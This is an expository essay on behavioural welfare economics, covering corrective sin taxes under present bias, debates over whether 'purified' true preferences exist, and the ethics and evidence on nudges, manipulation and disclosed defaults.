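When an error doesn't depend on a default, economists model how people choose, with the error as one term, and work out what people would choose without the error. In the usual model of present bias, people multiply every future cost and benefit by a fraction β. *Optimal taxes for sin goods* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2005) uses this model to design a tax on potato chips, which give pleasure now and harm health later.

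Suppose a bag of chips is priced at 2 and does 10 worth of harm to the buyer's future health. Judged in advance, it is worth buying only if the enjoyment exceeds 12. If β, the weight the shopper gives to future harm when choosing in the shop, is 0.7, they count the harm as 7 and buy whenever the enjoyment exceeds 9. A shopper whose enjoyment is 10 therefore buys the bag and loses 2 overall, by the standard they would have applied the day before. A tax of 3, which is (1 − β) times the harm, corrects this by raising the threshold from 9 to 12. Unlike a ban, the tax lets people who enjoy the chips enough keep buying them, and the government can return the revenue to consumers.

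O'Donoghue and Rabin treat the price as a future cost, because money spent on chips can't be spent on something else later. The shopper then discounts the price and the tax as well as the harm, and the corrective tax becomes ((1 − β)/β) × (harm + price), which is 5.14 in this example. A planner who knew the harm and β exactly would still need to know whether people feel a payment immediately or later.

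The planner also can't learn from the model why people discount the harm. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that β could equally represent excessive optimism about what chips do to one's health. Both explanations would fit the same purchases, but an overly optimistic person has a false belief that information might correct, and would choose the chips as readily in advance as in the shop. Goldin and Reck similarly object that conclusions about welfare in models of this kind often depend on choosing between models that are hard to tell apart from behaviour.

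### One tax for different people

People differ in β, and a shop can't charge them different taxes. Suppose half of shoppers have β = 0.7, the other half have perfect self-control (β = 1), and enjoyment is spread evenly in both groups. If they feel payments at once, the results are as follows:

- With no tax, shoppers with present bias buy bags that are worth up to 3 less to them than they cost in money and health.
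- With a tax of 3, they choose correctly, but shoppers with self-control pass up bags that are worth up to 3 more than they cost. The total loss is as large as with no tax.
- With a tax of 1.5, which is the average error, each group makes mistakes of up to 1.5. The total loss is half what it was.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that some tax is better than none whatever the mixture of shoppers, provided everyone counts equally. Among self-controlled shoppers, a tax of 0.1 deters only those for whom the chips were barely worth buying, and they lose at most 0.1 each. The present-biased shoppers it deters were making the worst mistakes, and each gains almost 3. The best tax can be substantial even when the bias is mild. In their own version of the model, the best tax is about 15 percent of the price if half of shoppers have a β of 0.9 and the harm is worth twice the price.

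If the government shares the tax revenue equally, people with self-control get back more than they paid, because they buy fewer chips. They can therefore gain on average from a tax that corrects other people's errors, while the people it corrects may lose more in tax than they gain in health. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that when there are only two kinds of shoppers, as here, a tax can benefit both groups on average if β is greater than the share of shoppers who have perfect self-control. This condition holds here, since β is 0.7 and the share is one half.

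Such averages are less reassuring when the people who buy most are poor, as they tend to be for cigarettes and sugary drinks. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky find in *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* that caring more about inequality can still justify a higher tax if poorer consumers respond more to it or make larger errors. They estimate the best US tax on sugary drinks at between 1 and 2.1 cents an ounce, using purchase records and a survey of people's nutrition knowledge and self-control. The estimate depends on measuring how much weak self-control raises consumption and treating that extra consumption as a mistake.

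### Why the long-run view should count

Treating an impulse purchase as a mistake means taking the person's view from a distance as the true one. O'Donoghue and Rabin justify this by saying that people disagree with their preference for immediate gratification at every other moment of their lives. This has some force, since the shopper approves of the purchase only in front of the shelf. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that the result depends on what one counts. Counting moments favours the long-run view, whereas counting the situations in which people decide might favour the short-run view, because people mostly choose food shortly before they eat it. A rare situation may also be the one in which someone thinks most clearly. People may judge their needs best when those needs are immediate and concrete, and underrate pleasure when they plan in the abstract.

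Asking the shopper which of her views should count doesn't settle it either. She has to answer before she reaches the shelf or while standing at it, and she is likely to favour the view she holds at the time. Under Bernheim and Rangel's basic method, a bag that gives between 9 and 12 worth of enjoyment is like the mug at $5. She rejects it in advance but buys it in the shop, so the method can't rank buying it against not buying it and provides no case for the tax.

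Bernheim and Rangel show how a planner could arrive at something close to the long-run view. If the planner counts only decisions that settle a whole plan at once, and ignores those made in stages, the best plan for a person is the one she would choose at the very beginning. This is partly because people cannot choose their past consumption, so no later decision covers the whole plan. The earliest view therefore prevails for lack of any recorded choice that could overrule it, though the person may have known little at that point about what she would come to enjoy.

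O'Donoghue and Rabin propose a scheme that doesn't require the planner to estimate β for each person. The government taxes chips heavily but sells a one-cent licence that exempts its holder from the tax in future. If people know how much they will enjoy chips, those whose enjoyment of a bag exceeds 12 buy the licence and the others don't, whatever their β. The tax only has to be high enough to stop people without a licence from giving in to temptation.

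Real shoppers would complicate the scheme. Visitors and people who forgot to buy a licence would face the full tax, so O'Donoghue and Rabin would lower it if there were many of them. Someone who applies for a licence while craving chips may overestimate how much they will want them next month. People who are too optimistic about their health would buy the licence and carry on as before. The scheme also favours the earlier decision over the later one. A woman who gives up chips in January and finds by July that she misses them more than she expected can still buy a bag, but she must pay a tax designed to hold her to a view she no longer holds.

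## Whether there is a true preference to recover

Suppose a woman gives up chips in January and misses them in July. A planner who taxes chips to hold her to the January decision treats that decision as her true preference. Economists who correct choices in this way treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstruct the preferences the person would have shown without them, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that in many cases there is no such preference to reconstruct, so even a planner with perfect evidence would not find one.

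### An agent inside a shell

Purified preferences, meaning what a person would choose without errors, must meet two conditions to be useful to Sunstein and Thaler. They must be the person's own judgements, since a planner who already had an objective measure of welfare would gain nothing by restating it as a purified preference. They must also stay the same when the context changes. Sunstein and Thaler reject giving cafeteria customers what they would choose on their own because those choices depend on the order of the dishes. If purified preferences depended on the order too, the same objection would defeat Sunstein and Thaler's own standard.

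Purification therefore assumes that people could reach a consistent ranking of their options by reasoning correctly, and that something prevents them from doing so. Infante and colleagues describe this as a model of an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The agent relies on the shell for information, calculation and carrying out its decisions, but inattention, limited cognitive ability and weak self-control make the shell unreliable. In *‘On the Econ within’*, their reply to Hausman, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain that the inner agent stands only for the assumed capacity to form consistent judgements through error-free reasoning.

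Their main complaint is that nobody explains how this capacity works. Behavioural economics began with the observation that people's actual mental processes need not produce consistent choices. Kahneman pointed out in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do. Someone might take the cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when that is at the front, because whatever stands out gets more of his attention and so more weight in his decision. This explains both choices equally well, and calling one way of attending correct and the other an error adds nothing.

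Defenders of purification might look for the inner agent in the reflective part of the mind. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein use a division some psychologists make between a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2. Infante and colleagues answer that the automatic processes evolved first, so they must have produced reasonably successful behaviour by themselves. The reflective processes came later and seem mainly to help when the automatic ones run into difficulty, which gives us no reason to expect them to produce a full set of consistent preferences unaided. Reflection might still sometimes lead to a stable ranking, but a planner who relies on one has to show that it exists in the case at hand.

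### Snacks and gambles

In Read and van Leeuwen's study, workers leaned towards unhealthy snacks when they chose in the late afternoon. Some would receive the snack after lunch and others in the late afternoon. Infante and colleagues explain that hungry people pay more attention to how filling a snack is and can imagine future hunger more vividly.

One might try to find the error by asking which choice better predicts what the worker will enjoy. The hungry chooser is in the same state as the person who will eat the snack if it arrives in the late afternoon, and the well-fed chooser is if it arrives after lunch. This comparison might settle which snack she will enjoy more, and sometimes the answer would be the Mars bar. But she also has to weigh enjoyment against health, and hunger probably affects that weighing as well. If she distrusts decisions she makes when hungry, she has a reason to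 disregard the late-afternoon choice, while a colleague who thinks that people with full stomachs are too ready to plan to eat apples all week has a reason to disregard the choice made after lunch.

The Allais paradox is a harder test, because the person who tried to reason his way out of it was an expert. The statistician Leonard Savage had built his own axioms for expected utility theory. When he first saw Allais's two choices he made the popular, inconsistent pair, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He then rewrote the gambles as prizes for a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

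| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so he decided to ignore them. Both choices then came down to whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for 10-to-1 odds in favor of winning $2,500,000. He found that he would not, concluded that he really preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, and felt that he had "corrected an error".

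The table doesn't show which of the two choices was the error, though. As Infante and colleagues point out, Savage decided by imagining a third choice and trusting his preference there over his preferences in the other two. That third choice also offers half a million dollars for certain, presumably the feature that drew him to Gamble 1, so it was hardly a neutral test. Had he trusted his preference for Gamble 4 instead, he would have corrected the first choice and taken Gamble 2. Savage himself wrote that this kind of decision calls for reflection and that deduction is of little help.

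Some economists have tried to make the correction by formula. Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey to go on. They start from cumulative prospect theory, which describes people as replacing each probability p with a weight w(p). In Allais's gambles, the chance of winning at least $500,000 falls from 100 to 99 percent between the first and second gambles, and from 11 to 10 percent between the third and fourth. The popular choices fit the theory if w(1) − w(0.99) is sufficiently greater than w(0.11) − w(0.10). The physician estimates the patient's weights, replaces each with the true probability, makes a similar adjustment for loss aversion and picks the treatment that ranks highest after these corrections.

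This treats the weights as misperceptions, but someone who has just read that the chance of winning nothing is 1 percent will say 1 percent if asked. People in Allais's experiment know the probabilities, though they choose as if they didn't. The physician still has to decide, and Infante and colleagues accept that she may adjust her patient's answers to fit a consistent model, which they call regularisation. Someone mapping unemployment has to do something similar with people who have two homes or none, and assigns each of them to one place without claiming to have discovered where they really live. The physician's adjustment is likewise acceptable provided she doesn't claim to have found what the patient wanted all along.

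### A flawless reasoner in the cafeteria

Thaler and Sunstein joke that textbook economics requires people to have Einstein's intellect, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's willpower. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all three and knows everything ever published, but is otherwise the same as Joe, an ordinary customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice shows what Joe really prefers, and that choice can't depend on where the cake is placed.

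SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If some formula converted these facts into a single correct answer, he could compute it, but neither behavioural economics nor the theory of rational choice gives us any reason to think that such a formula exists. He also has Joe's feelings, which incline him towards whichever dish is in front of him. If his reasoning leaves the question open, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following that inclination, so his choices can depend on the context just as Joe's do.

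A defender of purification could insist that a truly rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to make up a ranking where his reasons run out. The cafeteria director couldn't work out which ranking he would make up, and even if she could, she would learn nothing about Joe from an invented ranking.

Joe may not need a consistent ranking to avoid exploitation, though protection from exploitation is the usual argument for consistency. Someone who never exchanges anything she owns can't lose money through a series of bad swaps. Yet no fixed ranking of mugs and money would explain her behaviour, because she keeps whichever she starts with.

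The energy tariffs are different because the product is the same, so they can be ranked by price whatever the household feels or notices. SuperReasoner would pick the cheapest wherever it appeared on the list. A household that picks a more expensive one has made a mistake in the ordinary sense, and a planner can point this out without imagining an inner agent.

### Joe at the mirror

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, separates three criticisms of preference purification. The methodological criticism is that psychology gives no basis for attributing purified preferences to anyone. The epistemological criticism is that there is little evidence for particular claims about these preferences. The normative criticism is that policy should help people choose rather than satisfy their purified preferences.

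Hausman's use of purification is modest. He thinks preferences are useful evidence of what makes someone's life go well when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted, but he doesn't think that satisfying them is what makes it go well. Where inertia or short-sightedness, for example, distorts preferences, he would remove the distortion to improve the evidence. He is also wary of nudges, so one can accept purification as a way of measuring welfare without wanting governments to act on it.

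Hausman denies that inferring a person's true preference requires an inner agent. If Joe cares in general about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, Hausman thinks that is enough to infer that Joe really prefers fruit.

In their reply, Infante and colleagues describe Joe more fully, as someone who cares about health and appearance but also about small pleasures, such as a cream cake when he is hungry. He admires people who keep their resolutions, but thinks there is a place for spontaneity. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cakes. In the cafeteria, he would regret having to eat the cheaper fruit if he had brought too little money for cake. To call the cake a mistake, the planner has to treat Joe's preference at the mirror as his true one and discount his preference in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which preference is his true one doesn't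 help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when the planner asks.

Hausman also suggests experiments that present the options without bias. But experimenters have long known that some people choose one option over another and then name a higher price for the one they rejected. Choosing and pricing both look like fair ways to find out what someone prefers, and neither is obviously the unbiased one.

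The reply succeeds against an inference from regret felt in only one place, but it doesn't cover everyone Hausman might have in mind. Some people regret the cake at the mirror and also wish, while reaching for it, that they could stop. Their judgement is the same in both places, and only their behaviour departs from it. The planner can find out that they prefer fruit simply by asking them.

### Coherence without an inner agent

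Hausman left open what a purified preference is if no inner agent holds it. Thoma, in the 2020 paper that defends Bernheim and Rangel, shows why this needs an answer. If purified preferences are already in people's minds, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible for people who make the popular choices in Allais's gambles. If they are hypothetical, the planner has to explain what connects them with what the person wants now.

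One answer draws on the philosophical idea of structural rationality, which concerns how a person's beliefs, desires and intentions fit together, not the process that produced them. On this account, a person's purified preferences are those they would have if their attitudes were made coherent with as little change as possible. Suppose a woman intends to stay healthy, believes that she must choose fruit over cake to do so, and believes that the choice is up to her. Coherence then requires her to intend to choose the fruit. If she intends to choose the cake, the planner finds her purified preference by replacing that intention and keeping her other attitudes the same. This method doesn't assume a hidden reasoner inside her, so it answers the objection that purification relies on an unknown psychological mechanism.

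Two problems remain. The first, which Thoma raised, is why the woman should benefit from getting what a more coherent version of her would prefer. A defender can follow Hausman and treat the coherent preferences as evidence about her welfare, which doesn't require her to have them already. The second is that several coherent versions may be equally similar to her. She could also become coherent by dropping the intention to stay healthy. A defender can break the tie with a widely shared belief about welfare, for instance that health is generally good for people.

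That tie-breaker gives up much of what purification was meant to achieve. Coherence alone doesn't favor fruit or cake, so the planner chooses between them using a view about health that the woman may not share. The example also depends on the false belief that staying healthy requires refusing a particular slice of cake. A woman who understands that it doesn't can coherently intend both to stay healthy and to eat the cake.

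### Four axioms that come apart

Standard welfare economics did not face this problem because it assumed that people choose the same way in every context. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) call this assumption choice context-independence in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, an earlier version of their article on inconsistent choices. They treat it as a fourth axiom alongside the three values in the later article: normative individualism, normative context-independence and consumer sovereignty.

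If Joe takes soup over salad wherever they stand, normative individualism implies that soup is better for him everywhere, and consumer sovereignty and normative context-independence follow. If he instead takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front, the assumption that position doesn't affect his choices fails, and normative individualism no longer gives an answer. Consumer sovereignty then requires ranking the dish at the front higher, while normative context-independence requires the same ranking wherever the dishes stand, so no ranking satisfies both.

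A planner who wants to purify Joe's preferences has to give up consumer sovereignty and assume context-independence. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics: an impossibility result* sets out the same four axioms and concludes that this assumption has limited justification once behaviour varies. On this view, there might therefore be no general way to infer true preferences from incoherent ones.

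A purifier can accept the contradiction, since purification starts from the idea that people sometimes choose wrongly. Context-independence is also plausible in Joe's case, because the cake has the same taste and calories wherever it stands. The more serious difficulty is that the assumption doesn't determine which dish is better for Joe. It is consistent with fruit always being better for him and with cake always being better, and his choices don't settle the question because he sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other.

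### The precision fallacy

Much of this dispute turns on whether rational people must have consistent preferences. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, the most recent assessment, grants that they must and argues that purification still fails. Her example is someone looking for a flat, who has three to compare:

| | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
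| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

If she prefers whichever of two flats has more advantages, she prefers D to C for its size and commute, E to D for its size and surroundings, and C to E for its commute and surroundings, so her preferences run in a circle. An estate agent who charged a fee for every change of mind could profit from this indefinitely, which gives her good reason to break the circle. She can do so by reversing any one of the three preferences, and perhaps nothing in her desires favours one reversal over another.

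Vague desires can also leave a planner with no single true preference to recover. Suppose a flat-hunter views a row of flats that runs from very tacky to tasteful, each differing from the next by a detail as small as one ornate door handle. She has no preference between neighbours, yet she clearly prefers the last flat to the first. To be consistent, she would have to prefer one flat to its neighbour somewhere along the row, but her taste doesn't determine where.

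The fact that someone ought to settle on precise preferences doesn't mean she already has precise interests for an economist to measure. Until she settles, some questions about what is better for her may have no answer. In Allais's gambles, people can become consistent by being more cautious or less cautious, and Thoma suspects that often no psychological fact determines which would be truer to them. She doesn't claim that vagueness explains every inconsistency, and she thinks purification is easier where someone has simply misjudged how to get what they want.

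Purifiers who overlook the vagueness of people's preferences will intervene too often. A flat-hunter who wavers between two flats without losing anything by it isn't acting against her interests, but a planner who thinks she really prefers one of them may push her towards it. Thoma also doubts that planners resolve the vagueness at random. They tend to assume that people prefer the healthier snack, and the formula for correcting choices under risk imposes risk neutrality. She advises planners either to use a method such as Bernheim and Rangel's, which leaves some options unranked, or to bring in other values openly and under democratic control. The second option would no longer be means paternalism, since the planner would be supplying some of the ends.

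### When there is something to correct

It makes sense to say that a planner corrects a choice when the person ranks the options by a standard that stays the same in every context. Households that overpay for energy meet this condition, and so do the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment who picked a combination of gambles that was worse than another whatever happened. So does an employee who would raise her contribution as soon as she learned about the matching payments, whichever default she had started from. A smoker who wants to quit even while lighting a cigarette also meets it, although he lacks willpower rather than information. In all these cases the person has a true preference, though the planner might be wrong about what it is.

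People have no single true preference to recover in the cases of the mug at $5, the snack for next week, Allais's gambles and, for many patients, the choice between surgery and radiation. They answer differently in different contexts, and both answers come from things they care about. The two preferences are equally genuine, so a planner who steers people towards one is choosing between them.

Even if there is no true preference to recover, a planner may have good reasons for her choice. An employer has to set some default, and a cafeteria director can put the fruit first because she believes that health is good for people. The preferences customers form under different arrangements can be equally genuine without being equally good for them, if welfare consists in more than getting what one prefers. But the director then has to defend her view about health to customers who disagree, and can't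 tell them that she is only giving them what they already wanted.

Many policies affect both people who have a true preference and people who don't. Of the 37 percent of staff who would have followed either default at Madrian and Shea's company, some presumably wanted to join the pension plan but hadn't got round to the form, while others had no view. Enrolling the first group corrects their failure to sign up. The employer has to decide what is good for the second group, because they have no preference to restore.

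## Manipulation and the right to make one's own mistakes

When the employer judges correctly and the staff who had no view about the pension are better off in the plan, some of them might still object. One might say that the decision was hers to make, even if she would have made it badly. Another might resent that the employer got its way by counting on people not to return a form. The first objection applies equally to a law that forces everyone to save, but the second doesn't, because everyone would notice such a law.

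### Deciding badly for oneself

Mill thought that letting others force a person to act for his own good was a much greater evil than letting him ignore their advice and make a mistake. Lichtenberg observes that this sounds like a comparison of consequences, which could hardly show that interference is never worthwhile. Mill's argument that people usually know their own interests best could hardly show this either. But Mill called a person's independence in matters that concern only himself "absolute", and Lichtenberg suspects that Mill valued freedom for more than its results.

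Griffin gives autonomy great weight, and he would keep control of his life however badly he ran it. But autonomy is one item on his list of goods, and others can outweigh it.

In their 2003 law article, Sunstein and Thaler grant that autonomy matters in its own right, but call it "fanatical" to let freedom of choice override everything else in the settings they discuss. They think the right to opt out respects autonomy enough. This is a good answer to the view that autonomy always comes first, but not to Griffin's view, which requires only that a person loses something when somebody else decides for her. A right to opt out reduces that loss but doesn't always remove it.

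How much she loses depends on the decision. Few employees would think their lives less their own because their employer picked the pension plan's default investment fund. Many would feel differently about a decision on how they die, and planners set defaults there too, on the forms patients use to accept or refuse treatment in advance.

A default also displaces fewer decisions than the objection suggests. An employee who means to join the pension plan but never gets round to it makes no decision under either default. A colleague who has thought about it and wants to stay out can still return the form, even if the planner considers that a mistake. Only people who would have made a decision if the employer had left them alone lose one. The firm with the 5 percent default probably had some employees like this, since Choi and colleagues inferred that some staff there saved less than they otherwise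 would have.

People may also need to make mistakes to learn to choose well. Gill and Gill, in *The limits to libertarian paternalism*, report the worry that policies which spare people from thinking will replace independent thought. Thaler and Sunstein reply that information campaigns have educational value. Gill and Gill think this holds only for unbiased and explicit advice, and add that learning the best option in particular cases does not teach someone how to choose.

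Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, says that nudging may infantilise people in the long run. He compares it to a teacher who quiets a class by raising her voice and then has to raise it more each time. He also allows that the opposite may happen, and that people who are often nudged into taking salad may come to like it and eat better everywhere. It would be hard to find out which happens. If countries with more paternalistic policies had less responsible citizens, the policies might be the cause, or governments might have adopted them because the citizens were already irresponsible.

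People learn most from mistakes when the results come quickly. Someone who eats too heavy a lunch finds out that afternoon, but someone who saves too little finds out at 70, when the lesson is of little use. The argument for letting people learn from their mistakes is therefore weak for pensions. It is stronger for cafeterias, although diners also don't see the effect of many lunches on their arteries until late.

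### Getting round a person's judgement

Hausman and Welch, who object to planners imposing their will on choosers, also distinguish freedom from autonomy. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins 2018) quotes the main passages of their 2010 paper. Freedom, narrowly understood, depends on which alternatives a person can choose. Autonomy is people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation, whereas Sunstein's early concern was with how people form their preferences. An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan gives staff a new option, but one who designs the plan around their known weaknesses also pushes them towards a particular choice. Every option remains, but Hausman and Welch think that a push that isn't rational persuasion reduces people's control over their own choice.

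Hausman and Welch suppose that subliminal messages worked and that a government briefly flashed "Brush your teeth!" during popular television programmes. They think this might threaten liberty more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. A driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has still chosen to do so, from a smaller set of options, but the viewer who goes to brush his teeth has not chosen in that sense. Sunstein and Thaler's continuum would rank the two measures the other way, because it treats a measure as milder the easier it is to avoid.

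Bovens uses an example from Savage, the statistician who revised his answers to Allais's gambles, to explain how people can lack full control over their choices. People buying a new car often add an expensive radio, though they would never pay the same price for one the next day. When somebody points this out, they try to be consistent, either by refusing the radio or by telling themselves it would be worth buying tomorrow too. Bovens concludes that they had been acting on a rule they couldn't identify with. In the same way, no diner would give "it came first" as a reason for eating a salad. A diner who takes the salad because it came first is not fully in control of what she does, even if the salad is good for her.

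The same is true of a diner who takes the cake because the cake came first. Hausman and Welch accept this, and say that shaping a choice must be permissible when nobody can avoid shaping it. They also accept cooling-off periods and required choice, which offset a weakness without favouring any answer. They worry most about nudges that distort a decision more than it would have been anyway. The subliminal message does that, but putting the fruit first probably doesn't, so their remaining complaint about the cafeteria is the director's intention. They concede that even an honest argument may succeed because of the speaker's smile, but they think that trying to persuade someone with facts has a very different aim from trying to exploit their inattention.

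Other critics say that nudges are disrespectful. According to Gingerich (2015), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron finds "an element of insult" in Sunstein's advocacy of them. Hausman and Welch think that a government that regards citizens as directing their own lives should be reluctant to influence them except by rational persuasion. Sunstein replies in *The Ethics of Nudging* that nudges need not compromise dignity, and that some promote autonomy by letting people save their limited time and attention for what matters most to them.

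Whether a nudge is insulting seems to depend on what the planner assumes about people. An employer who enrols staff automatically because everyone puts off paperwork isn't looking down on them. Sunstein and Thaler, for example, suspected that they themselves would have failed to return the University of Chicago's parking form. An employer who hides the reason for the default because he thinks the staff can't be trusted with it has a much lower opinion of them.

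Some liberal critics also reject the way libertarian paternalists justify their policies. They hold that nudges limit freedom, and that a liberal state must justify such limits in a way that respects people's own, differing values. Libertarian paternalists appeal to welfare gains measured by corrected preferences, and the correction can replace values people actually have. If this is right, libertarian paternalism needs the same defence as any other paternalism. The objection is strongest against nudges aimed at people like Jane, who understands the dieticians' advice and prefers the cake. It is weak against the text messages that remind Luke to take his medication, since they serve a value he already holds.

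### A label, a default and a misleading frame

Critics often call nudges manipulative, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Lichtenberg lists several proposals, including that it requires deception, that it subverts a person's rational capacities and that it must be intentional. She doubts that one definition will fit every case and prefers to examine practices one at a time. For each, it helps to ask what the person is responding to, whether they could notice it, and whether they would object if they learned of it.

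In the first of three cases, a cigarette packet warns that smoking causes cancer. In the second, an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they object. In the third, a hospital that earns more from surgery than from radiation tells lung cancer patients only that 90 in 100 live through the operation, because it knows that fewer patients choose radiation when they are told how many survive rather than how many die. The answers in the table's last column are guesses.

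| Case | What people respond to | Could they notice? | Would they object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | A fact about smoking, and perhaps fear | Yes | Few would |
| Automatic enrolment | Implied advice, the trouble of leaving, or attachment to what they have | Yes, if they read the form | Some would, especially those who would rather have stayed out |
| Survival figures chosen for profit | A true figure, and a false impression of what the doctor thinks | They could work out the deaths, but not the motive | Most would |

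The hospital's patients are thinking about their decision. As Sher and McKenzie noted, a listener can reasonably take a doctor's choice of words as a hint of the doctor's opinion. The hospital uses that inference to lead patients to a false conclusion. This is wrong whether or not it bypasses their deliberation, and it would still be wrong if surgery were the better treatment for most of them.

Selecting facts isn't enough to make an influence manipulative. Lichtenberg describes an experiment in remote Ethiopian villages, where researchers showed people documentaries about others from the area who had escaped poverty by setting goals and working hard. Six months later, the films had slightly increased saving and school enrolment. The films were factual, but the researchers had made none about people whose efforts had failed. The villagers were responding partly to information and partly to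 encouragement, and both were in plain view. It is hard to imagine many of them objecting.

Automatic enrolment is harder to classify as manipulation because people stay enrolled for different reasons. One employee may take the default as advice, while another may stay because they find the opt-out form too daunting, so the policy bypasses their judgement. The employer can't tell from its records why each employee stayed.

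Bovens would ask how the result fits with what each employee wants overall. He is less troubled by nudges that help people who lack knowledge, put things off, give in to temptation or, as with organ donation, find the subject too unpleasant to think about. He is more troubled when people have thought about the choice and disagree with the planner. They may believe, sometimes correctly, that they are exceptions to the statistics, or the nudge may benefit society at their expense. In these cases he thinks the nudged action doesn't fit with the rest of what the person wants, much as when a clever salesman talks someone into buying a timeshare.

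### What a watchful person could see

Bovens also asks why Thaler and Sunstein accept the rearranged cafeteria but reject subliminal images. A government could announce either policy, so announcement can't explain the difference. Bovens calls this kind of openness "type interference transparency", because it tells people what kind of influence to expect. "Token interference transparency" means that people can recognise each particular influence when they meet it. A watchful diner can see that someone has put the fruit first, but nobody can see a subliminal image without special equipment.

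He considers requiring a sign by the counter to explain that the healthy snacks come first because many customers are trying to lose weight. He thinks such techniques "work best in the dark", so the sign would weaken them, and he requires only that a watchful person could in principle detect every nudge. This protects people who never voted for nudging, and it lets anyone expose a government that abuses its powers. If the government used subliminal images, citizens couldn't tell whether it was adding advertisements for its own re-election. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt also relies on transparency and democratic control to answer the fear that nudging gives governments unchecked power over citizens.

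This requirement checks planners better than it protects each person they influence. One alert customer who complains to a newspaper can stop an abusive cafeteria director, but the other customers still don't know why they took the fruit. In *Paternalism, Manipulation, Freedom, and the Good*, Lichtenberg sees this as one way coercion might be preferable, because a motorcyclist knows that the state is making him wear a helmet. She also thinks full disclosure is unrealistic in many places, since a cafeteria manager can hardly explain the size of every plate.

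### Telling people about the default

In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested whether defaults work only when people are unaware of them. They asked Carnegie Mellon University alumni and readers of the *New York Times*, about 50 years old on average, to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments a person would want if they became too ill to say. It covered an overall goal and a decision on each of five treatments, such as dialysis or a feeding tube. On each form, the researchers had already ticked answers that favoured either prolonging life or comfort, choosing between the two at random.

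Some participants learned before they began that the experiment was about defaults and that different people had different answers already ticked. The others learned this only after finishing. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked. The table gives the average percentage who chose comfort for the five treatments.

| Form | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
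| First form, without a warning | 46.9 | 30.2 | 16.7 |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7 | 41.2 | 9.5 |
| Second form, for people who had no warning at first | 47.3 | 36.3 | 11.0 |

The warning reduced the default's effect by more than two fifths but didn't remove it. Among the individual treatments, though, the default's effect remained statistically significant only for dialysis. Most of the reduction came from people whose forms favoured prolonging life. They chose comfort 11 points more often after a warning, compared with 4 points for the others. Over three quarters of participants named comfort as their overall goal, whichever answers the researchers had ticked. So the warning probably helped some people notice that the ticked answers didn't fit what they had just said they wanted.

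The decisions were hypothetical, and the participants were unusually well educated. But the experiment was a demanding test of the default, because people who knew that the researchers had ticked the answers at random had no reason to take them as advice.

Later experiments mostly show that defaults still work when they are disclosed. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews studies in which people decided whether to give to charity, answer extra survey questions or accept other defaults, with or without a message explaining the influence. Usually the message made no clear difference, and in some experiments it made people more likely to comply. In the main exception, the message reduced the share of participants who gave some of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 percent. In another experiment, people imagined acquiring an apartment, and a message made them less likely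 to keep default luxury extras but had no such effect on environmentally friendly ones. Perhaps disclosure matters most when people don't share the planner's aim.

Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 effects from 23 publications. On average, people followed a nudge more when a message disclosed it. That difference disappeared in the studies that included a group without any nudge, which show whether disclosure changes a nudge's effect. Michaelsen cites an experiment in which the message alone had a larger effect than the default it was supposed to disclose. Defaults produced 88 percent of the effects that Bruns and colleagues collected, and only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or a website. Bovens's guess seems to be wrong for defaults when little is at stake. There is much less evidence about cafeterias and other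 nudges.

These results are weaker evidence about consent. Michaelsen reports that in several studies no more than about half of participants could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the message. In two others, about a third noticed that the researchers had preselected an option, and a message pointing this out raised the share only to almost 60 percent. Researchers also tend to nudge participants into doing them a favour. One message said that by going along "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives", which is closer to a request than a disclosure.

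People who understand a message have not necessarily consented. If an employer assumes that staff who read the notice and do nothing agree to its influence, it has set a default for consent as well as for the pension. Knowing about an influence is also different from being able to resist it. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that a nudge can be easy to resist even if it isn't transparent, as when someone who hates fish walks past it without noticing that it was placed first. A transparent nudge can also be hard to resist, since a person who can't resist cake may know why the shop put it by the till.

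The second form in Loewenstein's experiment came closer to obtaining consent. Everyone knew about the defaults and had to answer again on a form with nothing ticked. Yet the answers of people who had started from different forms still differed by 11 points. Loewenstein and colleagues can't say exactly why, but they suggest that the first default may have led people to think about the decision in a way that supported it. If so, even an informed and active answer partly reflected which form the person happened to receive first.

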